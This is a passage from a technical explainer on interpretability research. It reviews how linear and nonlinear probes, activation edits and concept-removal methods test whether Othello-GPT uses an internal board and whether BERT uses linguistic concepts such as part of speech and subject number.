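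### How much do the flips add?

Garg computed such a baseline. Much of the board follows from who placed a disc where, and only the flips are hard to work out. So the floor is the accuracy a predictor can reach without simulating flips. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

Garg tested three versions of the simple information, each adding to the one before. The first contained only the move number and the position of the square. The second added whether either player had used the square in the last four moves, and the square's distance from the latest move. The third added who had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The table shows the floor for each version and the share of the headroom between floor and ceiling that a linear probe on Othello-GPT recovered.

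| Simple information | Floor, absolute | Share recovered | Floor, relative | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| … and recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| … and who placed each disc | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for absolute colour was right on 74% of squares. That beats the first two floors, so it might look as though the probe had found something. But knowing who placed each disc is enough to get 80% right, and against this floor the probe's score is

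(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The linear probe for relative colour was right on 98.6% of squares, which gives

(0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.93

or 0.92 with Garg's unrounded floor. (Rounding the accuracy to 0.99 first would give 0.95, because small differences matter when so little headroom remains.)

Both scores come from the same network, so its activations do contain information about flips. The negative result shows that a linear probe can't extract this information when trained to label pieces as black or white. Anyone who had used just that probe could easily have concluded that Othello-GPT tracks only who moved where.

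The floors in the table come from the best of several decoders, most of them nonlinear, which is a little unfair to a linear probe. When Garg repeated the comparison with only linear decoders, the floors fell to 0.762 and 0.803, but the absolute probe was still below its floor. Garg also used conditional probing with the placement information as the baseline. Adding the activations lowered accuracy by 0.001 for absolute colour and raised it from 0.808 to 0.989 for relative colour.

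### Why the published accuracies differ

Garg's scores are lower than the ones first published, and the gap is largest for the nonlinear probe on absolute colour. Garg's probe scored 89.2%, while Li and colleagues reported 98.3%. Garg used the network that Li and colleagues had released, which was trained on the same synthetic games. The choice of layer matters a little, because Garg's selection procedure picked layer 5 for absolute colour and the lowest published error was at layer 7, but these layers differ by only 0.7 points in the original results.

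The amount of training data probably matters more. Garg trained the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and so treats the scores as lower bounds. Garg's nonlinear probe recovered 45% of the headroom above the placement floor. The original 98.3% corresponds to about 92% of the headroom above the same floor, though the two studies tested their probes on different positions.

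The shortage of data hardly affected the probes for the relative board. With the same number of positions, the linear probe reached 98.6% and a nonlinear one 98.5%. Voita and Titov's online code gives a better score when a probe learns from few examples. By that standard, the relative board is related to the activations much more simply than the absolute board is, and adding a hidden layer doesn't improve a probe for it.

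A lack of data does not explain the low accuracy of linear probes on absolute colour. Li and colleagues reported up to 79.6%, but Nanda and colleagues, with millions of games available for training, got 75%, close to Garg's 74%. The two earlier groups may have scored different sets of positions, but this makes little difference to the conclusion because even 79.6% is below the floor of 80%.

### What a linear probe could still be adding

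The relative probe's success is much stronger evidence about the network than the original nonlinear probe's was. A linear probe can't follow a line of discs across the board and check what is at the other end. Given only the placements, it gets about 81% of squares right, so the network must have done the nonlinear work behind most of the remaining 19 percentage points, and the effect of flips is linearly present in its activations.

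The probe might still do some adding up, as it did for "at least one bit is 1" in the toy network. Othello-GPT might hold many partial clues about a square, for example that a particular move probably flipped it, and the probe might weigh them against each other. Garg notes that if the simple information included a rough approximation of the flips, the floor would be higher and the probe would get less credit. Nobody knows how high such a floor could go.

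### Other networks trained on Othello

All the probes discussed so far read networks of much the same design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They trained each model once from scratch and once from a version already trained on language. When trained on the full set of synthetic games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When trained on 2,000 games, the models had error rates from 34% to 77%, and those already trained on language often did worse than those trained from scratch. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates of about 3% to 6% even with the full set.

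Yuan and Søgaard wanted evidence that did not depend on probes, so they compared the models with each other. They took the activations of two models at the last layer and looked for a linear map that would turn one set into the other. In the unsupervised version, the procedure has no information about which activations come from the same position. It trains a second model to tell mapped activations from real ones, adjusts the map until the second model can no longer do so, and then refines the map using the pairs that match best. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of between 72.6% and 97.2% with their targets, depending on the pair of models. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.)

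The paper presents this as stronger evidence for an internal board than the earlier probes, and its abstract reports up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding". But the procedure matches one model's activations to another's without using the state of the board. Two models that receive the same moves and predict the same replies could well have similar activations at the last layer, even if neither represented the colours of the discs. The models were also trained on only 20,000 games. Those trained on synthetic games still predicted illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time, so their similarity did not come from having learned the rules accurately.

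Another result from the same study is more relevant to the board. In the examples that Yuan and Søgaard show from the two best models, the square whose embedding was closest to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. This suggests that the models had learned something about which squares are neighbours, but it isn't evidence that they track who owns the discs. The replication therefore shows that many kinds of language model can learn to play legal Othello, but it adds little to the evidence from linear probes that Othello-GPT tracks the flips.

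A network may not use the board to choose its moves, even if the board is easy to decode from its activations. Two different openings can lead to the same position with the same player to move, and a network that relied only on the board would predict the same moves after both. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that an Othello-GPT trained on championship games predicts a move after one such opening but not after the other. Yet Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes had read the board from a network trained on championship games with an error rate as low as 9.4%. The network trained on random games passed Vafa and colleagues' test, but that doesn't show which activations it relies on. Researchers had to change the board inside the network and see whether its moves changed too.

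## Does the Othello network use the board to choose its moves?

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses the board by changing one disc in its activations without changing the list of moves. The network's predictions should switch to the moves that are legal on the altered board if it derives them from the board, and stay the same if the board is only a by-product.

In the opening from earlier, Black plays C5 and White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. If a researcher edits the activations so that the disc on D5 turns from black to white, C6 stops being legal, because a disc there would no longer enclose anything, and B5, D3 and F5 become legal. No game leads to this board, since Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one. The network would therefore have to drop one move and add three for a board that can't have appeared in its training games.

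### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues began each edit by running the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer. They took the activations x at the latest move and let the nonlinear probe for that layer read the board. Then they chose a target board B′ that differed from the real one in a single square, and calculated the loss L, which measures how far the probe's output is from B′. Training a probe lowers such a loss by adjusting the probe's weights. Li and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the activations instead:

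x′ = x − α · ∂L(probe(x), B′) / ∂x

where α is the step size. They repeated this step, put the new activations back into the network and ran the next layer. They then edited that layer's output as well, and so on up to the last layer. The best results came from starting at the fourth of the eight layers, which meant editing five.

To score an edit, they compared the network's N most probable moves with the N legal moves on the altered board. The error is the number of illegal moves among the network's moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Both lists have N moves, so each illegal move takes the place of a legal one and adds two to the error.

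The edit reduced the average error from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 boards that it can't. The edited network therefore made about one wrong prediction for every 17 reachable boards and one for every 33 unreachable boards.

The relation c = s × m probably explains why the edits worked even though the probe reads absolute colours and the network apparently encodes relative ones. While the player to move stays the same, s is constant, so the gradient of c with respect to m is s. An edit from black to white therefore pushes the disc towards "mine" on White's turns and towards "yours" on Black's.

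Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with a single addition at every layer:

x′ = x + α · d

where d is the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they pushed the activations in the "mine" direction. This simpler edit was as effective as the gradient edit. It also worked for erasing discs, which they did by pushing towards "empty".

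| Edit | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Linear, one disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Linear, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Linear, "flipped" direction subtracted | 1.69 | 0.49 |

For the last row, Nanda and colleagues picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the direction that marks it as flipped. The network then often predicted moves as if the flip had not happened, so it seems to use this information too. This edit was less reliable than the others, perhaps because the disc's new colour was still present along the "mine" and "yours" directions.

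Other researchers have had similar success. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, reports near-perfect results from simple edits along probe directions. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) reports that every editing method it tested works under the standard rules, on both reachable and unreachable boards.

### Why a successful edit is evidence of use

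In the toy network, changing b flipped "a equals b" without changing the output. In Othello-GPT, editing only the encoded board, with the input held fixed, changes the predicted moves to match the edited board. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because each edit requires the network to add and drop particular moves, sometimes on squares far from the edited disc.

The unreachable boards rule out another explanation. Editing the activations to represent a reachable board might work by making them resemble those from some other game, including that game's list of moves. The network could then use that list to choose its moves and ignore the board. No game leads to an unreachable board, so edits that represent one can't work this way.

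Li and colleagues also used edits to find out which squares matter for a prediction. They altered each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move enclosed several discs in a line, only the one next to the new disc mattered, which follows from the rules. If a move encloses two opposing discs and the farther one changes colour, the new disc and the recoloured one still enclose the nearer disc, so the move remains legal.

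The main complication is that these edits change several layers. Li and colleagues found that after an edit at one layer, the next layer tended to change the disc back. Attention can still bring in information from earlier moves, where the board is unedited, and the residual stream retains what earlier layers wrote. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit several layers to change the predictions. They suggest that the network may partly correct for an intervention, as other language models do.

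Editing layer after layer overrides these corrections. The results therefore show that the network can base its moves on an altered board when the researcher keeps imposing it. They don't show which layer uses the board, or how much weight the network would normally give the board if other information conflicted with it.

Repeated edits might also affect the output directly, without any later layer reading the board. One of Li and colleagues' results is evidence against this for the gradient edit. When they edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the altered board, but too few layers remained for the network to adapt its moves. If the edit had been writing the moves directly into the output, it would have worked best in these late layers.

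### When the board is decodable but edits fail

Edits do not work in every network with a decodable board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* describes one-layer networks in which a linear probe can decode the board, but editing the board does not change the moves as it should. The smallest of these networks, with a single attention head, still predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A one-layer network has little computation left after the board becomes decodable, so it isn't surprising that no later computation uses it. But the result shows that a network can play mostly legal Othello without using the board that a probe finds.

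A failed edit is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the editing method may be at fault. *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* studies a simplified game in which discs never flip and legal moves depend on adjacency. A single probe decodes the board at every step, but steering with it fails. Another method, which maps boards to activations, can change single discs, but only when the researchers fit it to one point in the game at a time. Someone who tried only the probe could have concluded that the network does not use the board.

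### Steering one game with another game's probe

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato asked whether a network that learns two games has one board or two. They trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on equal mixtures of ordinary Othello and an altered game:

- *NoMidFlip*: a move flips only the two outermost discs that it encloses.
- *DelFlank*: enclosed discs disappear instead of flipping, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
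- *Iago*: the rules are those of Othello, but the tokens for the squares are scrambled.

They trained a separate linear probe for each game on the same network's activations and compared the directions. The cosine similarity was about 0.95 between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip in the early and late layers, but only about 0.67 between ordinary Othello and DelFlank. Still, the probe for ordinary Othello worked nearly as well for editing boards in either altered game as that game's own probe.

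The experiment shows that later layers respond similarly to pushes along either probe's directions, but it leaves open how closely the directions themselves must agree. If two directions of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.67, a push of size γ along one moves the activations by 0.67γ along the other and by about 0.74γ at right angles to it. The edit can succeed if the push along the correct direction is strong enough and the rest has little effect on later layers. Chawla and colleagues pushed at all eight layers at once, and they warn that this may be stronger than necessary.

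The scrambled game shows, by contrast, that directions that look unrelated can have the same function. The directions for ordinary Othello and Iago had a similarity of about 0.03, no more than chance. With a single rotation for each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. The researchers then ran the network on an ordinary game, rotated its activations partway through and let it continue. It predicted the corresponding moves in the scrambled game almost perfectly, except when they rotated the activations at the last layer.

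Although the network uses the same board format for ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, it still has to identify which game is being played, because many sequences of moves are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues traced this identification to a short path through layers 4 and 5. The layer-4 MLP writes a signal on the squares where the two boards differ and almost nothing elsewhere. One attention head in layer 5 passes this signal on, and the layer-5 MLP adds to it.

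When the researchers pushed this path towards one game, the predicted moves shifted towards that game. They examined the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was 0.48 before the intervention, 0.68 after a push towards ordinary Othello, and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. In a related experiment, a push at layer 5 made NoMidFlip moves more likely but hardly affected how well a probe could decode the NoMidFlip board. So the board a probe decodes doesn't determine the moves on its own, because the network can hold information about two boards and use another signal to choose between them.

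### How the network computes the board

A person would work out the board by playing through the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to do this for a game of up to 60 moves. It also can't take the finished board from the previous move and update it. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) points out that if the board is ready only at some middle layer, the network can't read it when processing a later move until after that same layer, by which point the new board should already be ready. The network therefore has to compute each board from partly processed information.

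Finding the empty squares is the easy part of choosing a move. Nanda and colleagues showed that attention heads in the first layer copy information about earlier moves into the activations for the current one. For each square, they compared the heads' output for a move there with the probe's "empty" direction. The average cosine similarity was −0.86, so playing on a square pushes the activations almost directly away from "empty".

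The colours are harder to compute, and the forum post by Lin and colleagues gives evidence that the network uses many local rules for them. One neuron in layer 1 (they number the layers from 0 to 7) responds when the latest move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This makes sense if the player who moved at A4 already had a disc on D4, because the move then flipped B4 and C4, and all three discs now belong to the opponent of the player to move. A neuron in layer 0 blocks the response when B4 is empty.

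The rule applies only to these squares and is sometimes wrong. It checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not whose discs are there, so it can update their encoded states incorrectly. Later layers then have to correct the mistake, and the network takes longer to reach the correct board. Lin and colleagues also saw the encoded state of many squares rise and fall over the first few layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up many imperfect clues. Their best guess was that the network had learned a "bag of independent heuristics", though they could not exclude a single compact algorithm alongside it.

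Some of the network's computation does not fit this description. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) examined rules defined by a direction, a number of discs to flip and the disc at the far end. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar also identified more general circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to another. A search for rules in single neurons would miss these circuits.

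### How the network reads the board

Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each square where a player might move. They then looked for neurons that respond to the patterns for one move. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 recognised 75.2% of all patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. The share rose to 90.6% when they lowered the threshold to 0.9 and included neurons that respond to patterns for more than one move.

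To test whether the network uses the patterns these neurons recognise, Lin and colleagues also removed the neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the probabilities for other squares changed by only 0.03 points. The effect is specific but small, which suggests that several neurons usually support each move. In the last layer, removing a neuron instead raised the probability by 15 points. Lin and colleagues think that these last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since a network trained on random games should give every legal move the same chance.

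Singh, Wen and colleagues automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the relative board, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. Each prediction used at most four yes-or-no tests in a row, such as "is E2 mine?". In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

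When they then replaced these well-explained neurons with the outputs of their trees, across several layers at a time, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, its accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees take only the current board and what the latest move did as inputs, so these neurons apparently depend on little else.

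In a more precise test, Singh and colleagues compared two patterns that make the same move legal, for instance one along a diagonal and one along a row. They removed the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, then measured the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal and in positions where only the other did.

| Effect on the legal move | Targeted pattern | Control pattern |
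|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Average fall in probability, 48 outer squares | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Below 10% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Below 1% of its original value, 48 outer squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

According to the paper's abstract, the effect was 5 to 10 times stronger than in the control. That is roughly right for the share of positions in which the move's probability fell almost to zero, but the average fall in probability was only about twice as large as in the control. In nearly two thirds of the targeted positions on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

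### A board followed by rules, or only rules?

These findings can be explained in two ways. On the board-first account, the network works out the state of the board and then applies the rules for legal moves to it. On the rules-only account, the network has many overlapping rules that each promote or suppress particular squares and moves, and a probe can decode the board because the rules' contributions add up to approximately the board state.

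Much of the evidence for local rules fits both accounts. A neuron that responds to a line of discs and promotes the corresponding move is what we would expect in the second stage of the board-first account. The network could also compute the board messily and still use the result to choose its moves. The accounts differ more clearly about what happens when the board and the history of the game are separated.

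If the network uses its internal board to choose moves, changing that board should change the moves, even when no legal game could reach the new board. Edits to the internal board had this effect. The network trained on random games also passed Vafa and colleagues' test with two openings. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which describes that test, also reports that this network kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones, while the network trained on championship games failed immediately. A network that relied only on familiar sequences of moves should have done worse than the one trained on random games.

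The order in which correct answers appear across the layers fits the board-first account less well. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which their probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's output weights would already give the right moves. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. It still happened when they required the probes to read only 90% of the squares correctly, or only the squares needed to make each move legal.

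One possible explanation is that a nearly full board allows shortcuts. Few squares are empty, and most of those are legal moves, so a network can do well by checking simple facts about each empty square. But edits to the board work almost as well after move 30 as before, so the network still uses the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several circuits for finding legal moves, or that early layers make a rough prediction and later layers use the board to refine it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) likewise treats Othello-GPT as combining a model of the board with brittle heuristics.

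Experiments on learning new tasks also suggest that such networks keep only part of the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took networks trained on Othello moves and trained them further to predict the whole board. Even when a predicted board was wrong, its legal moves often matched those of the true board exactly. In another test, they gave every board a random label and trained the networks on a few examples. A transformer trained on Othello gave the same label to two move sequences that led to the same board about 70% of the time, no more often than one without that training. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on heuristics. But the test measures how a network changes during further training, which is weak evidence about how it chose its moves before.

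Rare positions should best distinguish the accounts. If the network chooses its moves from the board, it should make mistakes mainly where its board is wrong. If it relies on separate rules, it may also fail where its board is correct but the position involves an unusual pattern that few neurons cover. Local rules can work perfectly on typical games and still have such gaps. Rare failures can also have little effect on an overall score. When Chawla and colleagues removed the path that chooses between two games, the total probability on legal moves fell only from 0.999 to 0.964, but the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold.

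The rare failures found so far in Othello-GPT don't settle the matter. The extra mistakes that Garg found after forfeited turns could come from a gap in the rules the network learned. They could equally come from an error in its internal board, because a network that misses the forfeit would confuse "mine" with "yours" on every occupied square. Similarly, illegal moves become more likely late in the game, but Nanda and colleagues' probes also become less accurate there. To separate the two explanations, one would have to collect the network's illegal predictions, check whether the internal board behind each was correct, and see whether correcting a wrong board also corrects the move.

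Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, also found that the directions the network uses to store individual squares share a structure. One can build them from a list of numbers for each square, a list for each colour, and a matrix that combines the two. If the network's rules were entirely independent, there would be no obvious reason for their results to share a format. But the network could still use different methods to compute what it stores in that format.

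The evidence favours a mixture of the two accounts. The network uses an internal board, which it seems to compute with many local rules and read with many others, and it probably also has shortcuts late in the game. The edits are hard to reconcile with a strict rules-only account, in which the board plays no part in choosing moves, but some moves appear before the board does, which is hard to reconcile with a strict board-first account.

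Even if every step turned out to be a local rule, the network could still have an algorithm. Another commenter on Lin and colleagues' post compares it to a program that checks for legal moves with a few nested loops. Such a program performs a long series of local checks, which would look like a collection of unrelated rules if they were all performed at once. On this view, the rules amount to an algorithm if a short description could generate them all. The rule about A4, B4 and C4 would then be one instance of a general rule for flipping discs, repeated across the board. Lin and colleagues' example counts somewhat against this, since a neuron that ignores the colour of the discs is not applying the real rule of Othello. But a short description might still cover the network's approximate rules and the corrections that follow them.

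## How can one test whether a network uses a concept that a probe finds?

The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal on any board, so researchers could edit Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board and check whether its moves were legal on the edited board. Most concepts that people probe for in language models have no such rules. For example, nobody can say exactly which words a model should predict without information about where phrases begin. A cruder test is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the network gets worse at its task.

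### Removing a concept

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this test to BERT. They first trained a linear probe to predict a concept. If w is a direction that the probe reads, scaled to length one, then

h′ = h − (w · h) w

removes the part of the activations h that lies along w, which leaves the probe nothing to read there. A second linear probe may still succeed by reading a different direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on the altered activations, removed its directions too, and repeated this until new probes did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. (The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, or INLP.) Then they let BERT finish its computation and measured how often it predicted the right word.

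Removing anything from the activations can do damage, so the control removed the same number of random directions. The experiments below edited the output of the last layer, so only the step that turns activations into words came after the edit. BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so it was right 94% of the time before any edit. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

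| Concept | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

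Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than chance, but removing them did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six concepts, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the concept hurt performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last. The test only covers computation after the edit.

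The errors BERT made after losing information about parts of speech are more convincing evidence that it used that information than the drop in accuracy alone. In a version of the experiment that hid the word to be predicted, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final". One would expect these mistakes from a model without information about what kind of word belongs in the gap.

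The result for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT has 768 activations per token, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its last step to use them. If the removal had destroyed only the concept, this should have repaired the damage. Accuracy returned to at least 92% for the other five concepts but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations must have destroyed other information as well.

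### How much of the damage is collateral?

Newer methods remove far fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes one direction, which runs from the average activations of all the other examples to the average activations of the examples with that label. LEACE removes about as many directions, and has been proven to prevent any linear probe from recovering the concept. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with the older method and both newer ones. The table shows the percentage of words that BERT still predicted correctly, with the random control in brackets.

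| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in two of the three cases, so by the method's own standard, we can't conclude from those results whether the network uses the concepts. This is unsurprising for grammatical relations, where INLP made 779 projections in a 768-dimensional space. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal.

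The results therefore still supported the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the effect appeared much smaller with more precise methods. INLP lowered BERT's accuracy by 85 percentage points, mean projection by 15 and LEACE by 7. The two more precise methods differ by a factor of two, although both left probes barely able to beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (2023) reports a similar pattern in other language models. Removing information about parts of speech made all of them worse at predicting text, but a less precise method made them worse still, so using that method alone would have overestimated the effect.

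The random control has also become easier to pass. Removing 12 or 45 random directions out of 768 hardly affects BERT, because random directions mostly miss the information the network uses. Removing almost any direction along which the activations vary a lot would do more damage. A stricter control would remove another decodable concept that takes up the same number of directions.

### When the removal takes other concepts with it

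Precise methods don't solve the problem of correlated concepts. Suppose a network predicts from a text whether the author is a doctor, and a researcher wants to know whether the network uses the author's gender. If most of the doctors in the data are men, a probe trained to detect gender may partly detect profession. Removing what the probe detects then damages the network's information about profession, so the network's accuracy falls even if it never used gender.

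Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that even under ideal conditions, a probe for a concept can use activations that encode the network's task instead. They assumed that separate activations encode the task and the concept, and that the concept's activations alone can predict it perfectly, so the task's activations can't make the probe more accurate. But training also maximizes the margin between the two classes. If the task's activations also predict the concept correctly for the examples closest to the boundary, giving them some weight widens the margin, so the probe uses them.

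A small example shows the consequence. Let the activations be two numbers, m for the task and p for the concept, and let the network answer "yes" whenever m is positive. It never reads p. Suppose the probe for the concept has learned the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). For an input with m = 1 and p = 2,

w · h = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

h′ = (1 − 2.2 × 0.6, 2 − 2.2 × 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

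The new m is negative, so the answer switches to "no". A researcher would conclude that the network uses the concept. The answer now also depends on p, which it didn't before, because the new m is 0.64m − 0.48p.

Kumar and colleagues found both effects in trained classifiers. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words such as "no" and "never", so a classifier might learn to look for these words. The researchers trained a classifier on data in which this cue never varied, so that it couldn't learn to use the cue, and then applied INLP to remove the cue. The classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level of correlation between the cue and the answer that they tried, except zero. In another experiment, they stopped INLP as soon as accuracy began to drop. By then, the classifier had become sensitive to a concept it had previously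 ignored.

Training the probe on data in which the concept and the task vary independently would help, but the researcher must know which correlations to break. Grammatical concepts are especially difficult to separate because they are naturally correlated. For example, a word's part of speech limits its possible grammatical relations, so it may be impossible to remove one without affecting the other.

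### Replacing a concept

Removing a concept also leaves the network in an unusual state. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be "locks" because "boy" is singular. If a researcher removes the subject's number from the network, neither verb form is correct, since every English subject is singular or plural. But if the researcher changes the number to plural, a network that uses this concept should switch to "lock".

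Removal and replacement can use the same direction. A simple form of replacement is

h′ = h − (w · h) w + t w

where t is a value typical of the new label. Setting t to zero gives removal again. Replacement is usually the better test because it predicts a particular output. Random damage can easily make a network worse, but it is unlikely to make it choose "lock" in this sentence and "locks" when the subject changes from plural to singular. The Othello edits were replacements of this kind, and so are interchange interventions.

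Any such edit should be complete, meaning that it changes the concept fully, and selective, meaning that it changes nothing else. (Hewitt and Liang use control tasks to measure a different kind of selectivity.) Elazar and colleagues had named both properties as ideals, and Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure them in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*

They edited the subject's number in BERT and checked the result with validation probes, which they trained separately from the probes that guided the edits. One validation probe read the number of the subject ("boy"), and another read the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which the edit should leave alone. The scores for a replacement are

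completeness = 1 − δ(prediction for the subject after the edit, certainty in the new number)

selectivity = 1 − δ(prediction for the other noun after the edit, the same prediction before it) / m

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m is the largest value it could take in that case. For a removal, the target is equal probability for singular and plural, and the researchers rescale completeness so that it still runs from 0 to 1. Their overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either of them is low.

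Each method has a setting for how strongly it edits. These are the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Gradient replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Gradient replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Gradient replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
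| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The gradient methods follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe's loss, in one step or several, to move the activations towards the new value, much as the first Othello edits did. They were the most reliable methods in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and AlterRep was in the last three. Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, and no method did well in both completeness and selectivity at every layer.

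AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so the large difference in their results comes from replacing the value instead of deleting it. BERT normally picks the right verb form 98.6% of the time. After AlterRep edits, it picked the wrong one almost every time, as expected if BERT uses the subject's number and the edits reversed that number. If the edits had merely done damage, BERT's accuracy would have stayed near 50%.

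The removal methods may be better than their scores suggest. The validation probes were trained only on activations for real sentences, in which the subject always has a number, so they might not give equal probabilities when the number is missing. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and take it as a sign that the idea of a "nullified" concept is itself problematic. The selectivity scores cover only one other concept, so an edit could leave the number of "keys" intact and still destroy much else.

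A perfect completeness score also only shows that another probe reads the new value. The network may read the concept from somewhere else.

### Brackets

Sharma and colleagues' bracket transformers, in which probes can decode nesting depth but removing it has no effect on accuracy, look like a clean case of an unused concept. The results for a second concept, distance, look even cleaner. (Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.) Sharma and colleagues removed the directions that a distance probe had found and compared this with removing random ones:

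| Directions removed, out of 64 | Change in accuracy, distance | Change in accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Removing random directions did far more damage than removing the directions the probe had found, so most of what the network needed for its answer lay outside the probe's directions.

But the network may have used depth and distance earlier. The probes read the activations after the second layer, which is the last, and the researchers seem to have removed the directions there too. By that point, attention has already found the matching bracket. When they instead removed the corresponding directions from the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a drop would be very unlikely if the network didn't use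 depth and distance. The removal from the activations shows only that the final step doesn't need them, as Elazar and colleagues suspected of phrase boundaries.

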